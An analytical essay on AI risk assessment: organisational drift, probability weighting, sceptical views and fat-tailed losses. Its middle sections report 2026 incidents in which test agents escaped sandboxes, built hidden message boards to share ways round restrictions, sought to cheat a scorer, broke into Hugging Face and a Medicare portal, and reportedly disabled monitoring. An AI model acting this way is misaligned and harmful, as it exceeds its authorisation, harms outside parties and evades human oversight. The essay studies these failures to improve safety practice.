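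**Structural secrecy** occurs when information stays where it was produced because people have separate jobs and report to separate managers, even when nobody is hiding it. At Three Mile Island, operators had learned to deal with small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them, so safety information did not reach the people with the knowledge and authority to use it. In AI companies, researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour may document what they find but have no power to delay the model's release. Barkett and colleagues cite public resignations by safety researchers who said that their employers put products first. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, but they may know things that outsiders cannot check.

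**Erosion of independent oversight** was most advanced at Boeing. Boeing employees acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee, and agency managers overruled their own engineers' objections. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that write, run and enforce their own safety tests. "Erosion" seems the wrong word for these companies, because they never had an established regulator. The problem is closer to an absence of oversight, and the remedy would be to create it rather than restore it.

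The three disasters show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost every large organisation has deadlines and separate departments, and researchers who look for drift in risky industries will usually find some. A stronger test would compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not.

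### What a clean record can prove

Fifteen clean releases, as in the earlier example, rule out only a risk above about 18% per release. The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of this limit for any number of releases, *n*. Setting the chance of a clean record, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% gives the highest risk per release, *p*, that the record leaves open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty releases without a disaster are therefore compatible with a risk per release as high as about 3/30, or 10% (9.5% without the approximation). At a 9.5% risk, a company with this clean record would still have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in its next ten releases. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 clean releases in a row, or 25 years at one release a month.

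*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 24 earlier flights could rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight, even leaving aside what engineers had learned about the O-rings.

Barkett and colleagues go a little too far in calling it logically invalid to infer safety from the absence of disaster. Suppose an assessor initially considers a 10% risk of disaster per release and a 1% risk equally plausible. The chance of 30 releases without a disaster is about 4% under the higher risk and 74% under the lower, so after such a record the assessor should favour the lower by about 17 to 1. But as with the quiet decade in the earlier cyberattack example, the assessor can barely use this record to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

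Counting only disasters also ignores most of the useful evidence. The earlier shuttle flights returned their crews safely, but engineers found damaged seals after some of those flights, which were a sign of danger. A company with 30 uneventful releases has more reason for confidence than one with 30 releases and a dozen escapes that were contained, though neither has had a catastrophe.

Kroll and colleagues warn that analysts often multiply the failure probabilities of separate components, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk. Suppose a dangerous action must get past three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if a shared weakness disables all three once in every 1,000 attempts, the true risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the calculated figure. An assessor who makes this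 mistake has identified the danger, and may even have each component's failure rate right, but still underestimates the overall risk.

People who know about a danger in general can still miss it in a particular design. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias, but they used past healthcare costs to measure how ill people were. American health services spend far less on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

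Kroll and colleagues think fears about hypothetical future AI distract from harms caused by real systems. Barkett and colleagues are instead concerned with a catastrophe so large that society could not learn from it. Both groups use the same theory of organisations, so a regulator cannot use the theory alone to decide which AI dangers deserve more weight.

### Drift or learning

The evidence that AI companies are drifting into accepting dangers as normal would look much the same if they were learning from experience. A company that loosens a safety rule may have grown careless, or it may have found that the rule was badly designed. Barkett and colleagues admit that this ambiguity affects all their main evidence, which consists of the departures of safety researchers, the revisions to company policies and the gap between test results and safety in use. Nobody could show conclusively that a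 company had come to accept a danger as normal until that danger caused a disaster.

Researchers could partly test whether companies are learning or drifting by collecting successive versions of their safety policies, coding each change as stricter or looser, and comparing the dates with outside events. If companies are learning, their policies should change when new safety information arrives. If they are drifting, changes should follow competitive events such as a rival's release, and the wording should grow more permissive over time.

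The test is worth running, but its results would be hard to interpret. Releases and incidents now come so close together that many revisions would follow both a release and an incident. Loosening a rule may also be the correct response to evidence that a risk was smaller than the company had feared. The people classifying the revisions would need to judge why each rule was changed, as well as whether it became looser or stricter, ideally without knowing which company had changed it.

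Warnings are also harder to recognise in AI than in the historical engineering cases. An inspector can measure how far an O-ring has eroded, but researchers often cannot tell whether a model's strange action is a warning or ordinary behaviour. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift harder to see and therefore more dangerous. It also makes drift harder to prove, since a practice can only deviate from a norm that somebody has set, and in a young industry whatever the leading companies do tends to become the norm.

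AI companies are also much more open about their risks than NASA or Boeing were. They employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own models might go wrong. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help if deadlines and reporting lines stay the same, but concede that this claim is easier to make than to verify. An incident in the summer of 2026 left an unusually detailed record for checking it.

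### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes, isolated computing environments without internet access. They escaped, and between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until July 20, although its staff had seen related behaviour since late May.

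The agents had turned an internal software service into an unauthorised message board, where they left each other notes, requests and tips on getting around restrictions. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records what people noticed and what they did:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
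| June 27 | After an automated alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | The overloaded service failed, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed known weaknesses; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
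| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led investigators to the agents and then to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face, then told the public on July 21 |

The decision on June 27 looks worst in retrospect. Responders had linked the activity to the message board two weeks before the break-in, but the test continued. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. This fits structural secrecy very closely, because even if nobody hid anything, the people who knew about the board worked in a different part of the company from those with the authority to act.

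After the July outage, OpenAI made prompt and fairly thorough repairs and reported a flaw in the software to the developer. But the staff treated the problem mainly as a weakness in a service and paid too little attention to why the agents were looking for weaknesses. The repairs happened to erase the message board, but the agents had built a new one by July 8, the day after testing resumed.

The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* describes other warnings. It cites a Reuters report that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests, and quotes an anonymous employee who told *TIME* that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that "we always try to patch them". If that is the usual response, it resembles NASA's handling of the O-rings, in which each anomaly was followed by another flight rather than a decision about whether to keep flying.

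*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents had also used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. If the employees' account is accurate, some of the secrecy was deliberate, and Vaughan's theory of well-meaning drift would not explain it.

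### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI accepted part of the blame in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, published the same day, uses "could have" instead. Only the first wording concedes that staff ought to have acted on what they knew.

OpenAI also found a gap in its monitoring. It already ran automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, known as chain of thought, during many training runs and most internal coding work. It did not run them on these tests, which deliberately measured dangerous skills with other protections switched off. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because its researchers had used lessons from the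 incident to improve detection of this kind of behaviour.

METR, a nonprofit that studies how dangerous AI systems could become, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to cheat the test's automatic scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would hold clues about how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

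METR did not assess whether OpenAI's staff should have acted sooner. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the observation in late May. Almost all of the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. Three researchers had six days on site, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI's own publications and what employees told reporters.

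In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI chose both the investigators and what they could see. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. It disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for access. Such dependence can give even honest and competent investigators reasons to be gentle, which is a milder version of the problem at the Federal Aviation Administration.

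### Which kind of neglect it was

OpenAI had plainly identified escape as a risk, so a failure to foresee it explains little of the incident. The company had designed the test environment partly to prevent uncontrolled connections to the outside world. In May 2026, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from sandboxes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI had contributed models and confidential information to that report.

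OpenAI may have omitted a narrower possibility, that hundreds of agents in separate tests would start working together. It calls the incident the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorisation. It also says that such behaviour did not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, so responders may not have known which specialists to call. But an internal team saw an agent on the message board in late May, and after that the company could no longer treat communication between agents as unforeseen.

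The decision on June 27 looks more like underweighting than inaction. The staff who let the test continue presumably thought serious harm was unlikely, though nobody has published the probability they had in mind. For the company as a whole, inaction best describes the six weeks before the break-in, because its staff had seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over an internal service. OpenAI could have stopped the test or monitored it more closely without knowing that Hugging Face would be the target.

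This judgment is vulnerable to hindsight. Whether the on-call staff made a mistake depends on how many similar alerts came to nothing, which OpenAI has not said. If, for illustration, stopping a test costs $50,000 and a break-in costs $10 million, stopping is worthwhile when more than one such alert in 200 leads to a break-in. If only one in 2,000 did, letting the test run was a reasonable decision with a bad result. The Decoder relays reports that OpenAI ran so many tests at once that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data, which would make a single alert easier to dismiss and the share of alerts that lead to break-ins harder to know.

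OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These changes look like learning by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, since they followed new safety information. The psychology of experience also predicts such changes after a vivid incident. A better test will be whether OpenAI still pauses after months of false alarms, when a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

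Anthropic and Meta later said that their systems, like OpenAI's, had gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Similar failures at several companies suggest that the cause is more than one team's carelessness, but they do not show that the other companies missed warnings as OpenAI did.

### The Medicare breach

A second OpenAI incident that summer involved a slower failure. On June 19, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance programme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

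OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia four weeks later, on September 10, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was sensible, but the agency that ran the portal could have helped with it.

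In the Hugging Face case, people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble before the harm occurred. The known delay in the Medicare case came after the breach, so acting faster in August could not have prevented it, but could have let the agency close the weakness sooner. The agency's first failure was in detection, and only the weeks after August 12 look like inaction.

The Australian government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why. Services Australia did not notice OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The public found out in late September. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety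 measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that in October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament.

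## The view that dramatic AI risks get too much weight

OpenAI's missed warnings are evidence of neglect, but break-ins and stolen data are smaller dangers than the ones that get the most publicity. Some researchers think that human extinction and machine takeover receive far more weight than the evidence supports. If they are right, trying to correct neglect could lead governments to restrict a useful technology to prevent something very unlikely, and leave them with less money and attention for the damage AI is already doing.

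### Why a small risk can loom large

According to prospect theory, people choose as if they multiplied the value of each outcome by a decision weight, *w*(*p*), instead of by its probability, *p*. The version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 uses this weighting function:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. Their estimate for losses was about 0.69, which gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4% and a 0.1% chance a weight of about 0.8%. Small risks therefore get several times too much weight, and making a risk ten times smaller reduces its weight only about fivefold.

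The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect* that people also care much more about a fall in risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%. With γ at 0.69, the first fall is worth about two and a half times as much as the second. This could make a ban on some kind of AI look better than a cheaper measure that removes most of the danger.

The description-experience gap suggests the opposite error for risks people know from experience, but nearly everyone knows about AI catastrophe only from descriptions.

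Sunstein's own theory is that strong emotion can drive probability out of people's minds almost entirely. They concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine a study that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid taking part. The median offers were:

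| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The weighting function cannot explain this difference, because its weights depend only on probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* makes the same point about prospect theory in general.

Sunstein got a weaker result when he surveyed 83 law students about how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold higher risk raised the average offer by 173%. When he described it in gruesome detail, the increase was only 81%. This fits the theory, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Other researchers compared nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas that provokes much less outrage. The difference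 in outrage affected people's responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

Human extinction is so frightening that the public may well respond to a one-in-a-million chance of it much as they would to a 1% chance. Professional assessors should be less prone to this, since Sunstein expects experts to pay closer attention to probability, though they have biases of their own.

Alarm can also spread from person to person. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Sunstein and Kuran, 1999) describes a self-reinforcing process in which a danger seems more plausible as more people talk about it, which gets still more people talking. Some join in because they take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet to stay on good terms with others. Activists can start this process deliberately.

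Sunstein and Kuran cite the crash of TWA Flight 800 off New York in 1996, which killed all 230 people on board. Many Americans suspected terrorism, and the government tightened airport security, but investigators eventually blamed a fuel tank explosion. Sunstein and Kuran treat the episode as a costly mistake. Five years later, however, the September 11 hijackers got past lax airport screening, so the public had good reason to worry about terrorists on planes even though it was wrong about the crash. Sunstein and Kuran accept that campaigns of this kind sometimes benefit society. As remedies, they propose protecting civil servants from mass pressure and giving people an accessible database of scientific findings on risk.

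### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed sceptical case about AI, and it relies more on the history of technology than on psychology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

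Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis performed well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add delays.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. But astronomers took the 2% seriously enough to keep measuring. Calling a risk speculative is therefore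 a reason to investigate it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want more research.

In the best-known story of misalignment, the "paperclip maximizer", an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody would give such a system that much power. They argue that it would fail much earlier, for example as a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible", and that its makers would then shut it down and redesign it. They see deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining the systems' internal workings and using other AI to detect it. They also want most defences to be outside the model, such as stronger computer security and screening of people who order materials for biological weapons.

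Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal in this sense, its more important risks are discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. Protecting against a takeover could make some of these worse. Allowing only a few companies to build powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same flawed model. This is the most persuasive part of their case, because it means that giving extinction too much weight does harm even if society has plenty of attention to spare.

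### The case against extinction probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that estimates of extinction risk from AI rest only on personal judgment. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of anything similar to extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

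Forecasters' past scores are little help in judging how well they estimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better forecaster reliably using the Brier score. It would take about 100 million using the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters more heavily when something they called nearly impossible happens.

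The essay gives several reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high:

- People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.
- In the AI safety community, stating a high probability of doom may have become a sign of commitment.
- The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about extinction.
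- The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a number near the top of the plausible range.

The argument about scoring is weaker than it looks. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the right forecast is the average, about 0.5%, which is also the figure needed to calculate expected loss. This forecast is not inflated, even though it is about 50 times the lower possibility.

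The points about motives are plausible but hard to test, and both sides can make them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) says that *AI as Normal Technology* is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Forecasters have sometimes erred in the direction sceptics would expect, as when they overestimated how much AI models would help people in a wet-lab trial.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let others track who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to publish forecasts about progress, but it does not solve the problem of checking estimates of tiny risks.

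The Brier score is just as poor at exposing estimates that are too low. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk but set them aside, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify the high estimates they rely on. This is a reasonable rule for passing laws, but it doesn't establish whether the estimates are too high, which an assessor needs to know.

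### Whether dramatic risks crowd out duller ones

In *Gray Rhino Risks and Responses to Watch in 2024* (2024), Wucker, who coined the term "gray rhino", called talk of AI becoming sentient and destroying humanity "a dangerous distraction from immediate issues". Wucker considered misinformation the biggest AI risk, and also listed carbon emissions, water use, privacy, amplified human biases and shocks to education. Bremmer has similar worries about distraction, as do Kroll and colleagues.

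Some of these harms have far better evidence behind them than extinction does. But the distraction argument depends on attention to one risk reducing attention to another, and Wucker offers no evidence that it does. Worry about extinction could lead governments to hire AI specialists who then work on other problems too. Surveys of how regulators spend their time and money before and after a wave of publicity about extinction risk would help show which effect occurs.

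People can overestimate duller harms too, so a risk's dullness is a poor guide to whether assessors have neglected it. Misinformation ranked as the top global risk for the next two years in a World Economic Forum survey with about 1,500 respondents. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. They also observed that some of the harm chatbots did to users' mental health had surprised most people. Experts had discussed chatbots and mental health before, but few had predicted that excessive flattery would contribute to what the press called "AI psychosis".

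### Two groups who could not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment in April and May 2023 to find out why informed people disagree so much about extinction. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

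Concerned and sceptical participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These small changes had little to do with persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

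Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They did not disagree about whether powerful AI was coming, either. Asked about AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically important fields, the sceptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next:

| Issue | Concerned group | Sceptics |
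|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | More intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones | The world usually changes slowly |
| Long theoretical arguments | Worth some weight | A poor way to predict the future |
| Median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The very bad outcomes in the last row included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Much of the dispute is about timing. The sceptics also doubted that even an advanced AI could easily kill every human, and they expected society to respond better to the danger.

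Participants then looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if it was no. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Developments in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, would mostly influence the concerned group, while evidence of lethal technologies or harmful attempts by AI to gain power would mostly influence the sceptics. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities would have little effect on either group's views.

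Both groups would also change their views if their peers did. This resembles an availability cascade, but the Forecasting Research Institute thinks it more likely that participants would treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence.

The two medians differ by a factor of about 170, so at least one group is badly wrong, but the experiment cannot show which. The 20% figure also does not represent the opinion of AI experts in general, because the organisers deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly.

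The sceptics still took small risks seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If an existential catastrophe killed all of roughly 8 billion people, the sceptics' 0.12% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 9.6 million lives. Someone who accepts that figure could still think governments spend far too little on preventing such a catastrophe.

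### Overreaction and neglect in the same society

A society can overweight one danger while neglecting another, and research on probability neglect predicts that it will. Sunstein reports that people tend to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". They will pay almost nothing to insure against a risk below a threshold, and much more than its expected cost to insure against one above it. In one study, 90% of participants said they would not wear a seatbelt if the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip, which adds up to about 1% over 40,000 trips. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests using the same psychology to fight both "hysteria and neglect", since a reminder of a real disaster can persuade people to take precautions they would otherwise skip.

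Vividness also affects what people notice within a single company. OpenAI's June 27 alert concerned suspicious network activity, which is much less frightening than a machine takeover. Staff can worry about catastrophe and still miss an undramatic early sign of trouble. An assessor who fully accepts Sunstein's account of exaggerated fears should still check for neglected dangers, particularly dull technical faults.

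### Where the events of 2026 strain the sceptical case

The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against three of Narayanan and Kapoor's views. Their 2025 guide says AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but the break-in happened during a company's internal tests. They expected developers to shut down and redesign a system that took instructions too literally or broke rules to finish a task. OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking rules and let the test continue. The guide also says that keeping AI under control without perfect alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but one of the leading AI companies failed to do it for several weeks.

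The incident is weaker evidence against the sceptics' view of extinction risk. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and there is no sign that they sought lasting power. If OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have caught them in time, that supports the idea that control is an engineering problem. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, and agents breaking out and attacking another company comes fairly close to such a demonstration. But breaking out of a test is different from self-copying or resisting shutdown, so the incident should probably raise their estimates only modestly.

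The economic part of the thesis has held up better. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is a normal technology. He accepts that its effects on jobs have been slow, citing average economic growth and unemployment below 5%, but thinks its dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if AI capabilities advance quickly, so rapid progress in capabilities does not refute the thesis. They concede that they could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

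They replied to Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published two months before the break-in. They say their argument about slow adoption was not meant to cover deliberate misuse, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. They admit that AI might shift the advantage in cybersecurity to attackers for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They think restricting access to the best models would gain at most a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind.

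Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend heavily on finding and fixing weaknesses in vulnerable systems and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. They call governments' record on such measures "underwhelming". They blame this partly on slow lawmaking and poor coordination between agencies, and partly on the appeal of restrictions that a president can impose alone and that fall mainly on AI companies.

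## The view that single probabilities are the wrong tool

People who think society neglects AI dangers and people who think it exaggerates them both tend to assume that each danger has a correct probability, and that assessors' estimates are too low or too high. Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan", thinks the mistake is relying on a single probability at all, because it doesn't measure how bad a disaster will be. An organisation could estimate the chance of an event correctly and still go bankrupt when it happens.

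### Whether it happens and how much it costs

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader whose boss asks if the market will go up or down. The trader answers "up", but the boss then discovers that the trader has bet on a fall. The answer and the bet are consistent. If the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%, it will probably rise, but its average change is a loss of 1.1%.

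The trader's answer is a binary forecast, which covers only whether something happens, but most real losses vary in size. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, had already warned that decision-makers often confuse binary predictions with exposure to such losses. Philip Tetlock is the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters, and he and Taleb later fell out over the tournaments' value.

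"Will an AI-enabled cyberattack cause at least $10 billion in damage this year?" is a binary question, and the answer is the same whether the damage is $10 billion or $500 billion. How much this matters depends on the distribution of losses. Human height has a thin tail, so people taller than two metres are on average only slightly taller than that. In a fat-tailed distribution, a few extreme cases can make up most of the total. The standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than *K* is

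P(loss > *K*) = (*L* / *K*)^α

Here *L* is the smallest loss the model covers, and α, the tail index, measures how quickly larger losses become rarer. A smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is greater than 1, the losses beyond *K* have an average size of

*K* × α / (α − 1)

The average size of events above the threshold is 1.5 times the threshold when α is 3, and 7.7 times when α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses as an illustration. These ratios stay the same however high the threshold is. Taleb concludes that there is no "typical" disaster under fat tails.

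In the first section's example of a $10 billion cyberattack, an assessor who estimated the annual chance at 0.1% when it was 1% wrongly rejected a safeguard costing $50 million a year. Suppose instead that $10 billion is only the minimum loss and α is 1.15. The average attack then costs about $77 billion, and the expected loss is about $770 million a year. Even with the wrong probability, the assessor would estimate an expected loss of about $77 million a year and buy the safeguard. A better estimate of severity can therefore matter as much as correcting a tenfold error in the probability.

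Taleb also uses the distinction to dispute the view that people exaggerate rare dangers. He accepts that people overweight small probabilities in experiments like those behind prospect theory, where the possible loss is a fixed sum. But he denies that this shows they overestimate real risks, where the possible loss has no fixed size. Someone can overestimate the chance of a disaster and still underestimate the expected harm.

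### What fat tails do to averages

Fat tails also make averages very hard to estimate from experience. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives an example in which 85% of observations fall below the average and half fall below 13% of it. Someone judging from a typical run of years would greatly underestimate the danger. For a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.13, it would take 10^14 observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve.

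When α is 1 or less, the model has no finite average, and Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo put pandemic deaths in this group. Actual deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the true average must be finite, but it depends almost entirely on the largest pandemics, which are very rare.

There is too little data on serious AI incidents to estimate a tail index for them. The 2020 paper associates the most dangerous tails with multiplicative processes, such as contagion, in which each case causes more cases. Harm from self-spreading malware written by AI could therefore have a fat tail, while harm from a diagnostic tool's errors in one hospital probably would not. Fat tails are a reasonable assumption for some AI risks, but not for all.

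### The argument with Tetlock

In the same paper, Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it used sports-like tournaments in place of proper statistics for extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to replace such statistics. American intelligence agencies had sponsored them to improve analysts' answers to questions whose answers would soon be known, and the organisers had picked questions about events that experts thought 10% to 90% likely.

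They argue that better probabilities and better protection against extreme risks are complements. Any alarm system has to trade missed threats against false alarms, but more accurate forecasters can catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms. In their illustration, loosely based on tournament results, superforecasters who catch 84% of real threats also raise an alarm over 50% of harmless cases. Ordinary forecasters who catch the same share raise an alarm over 67%. If only 10 of 1,000 possible threats were real, superforecasters would raise about 495 false alarms and ordinary forecasters about 663. Society still has to decide how many false alarms it will tolerate.

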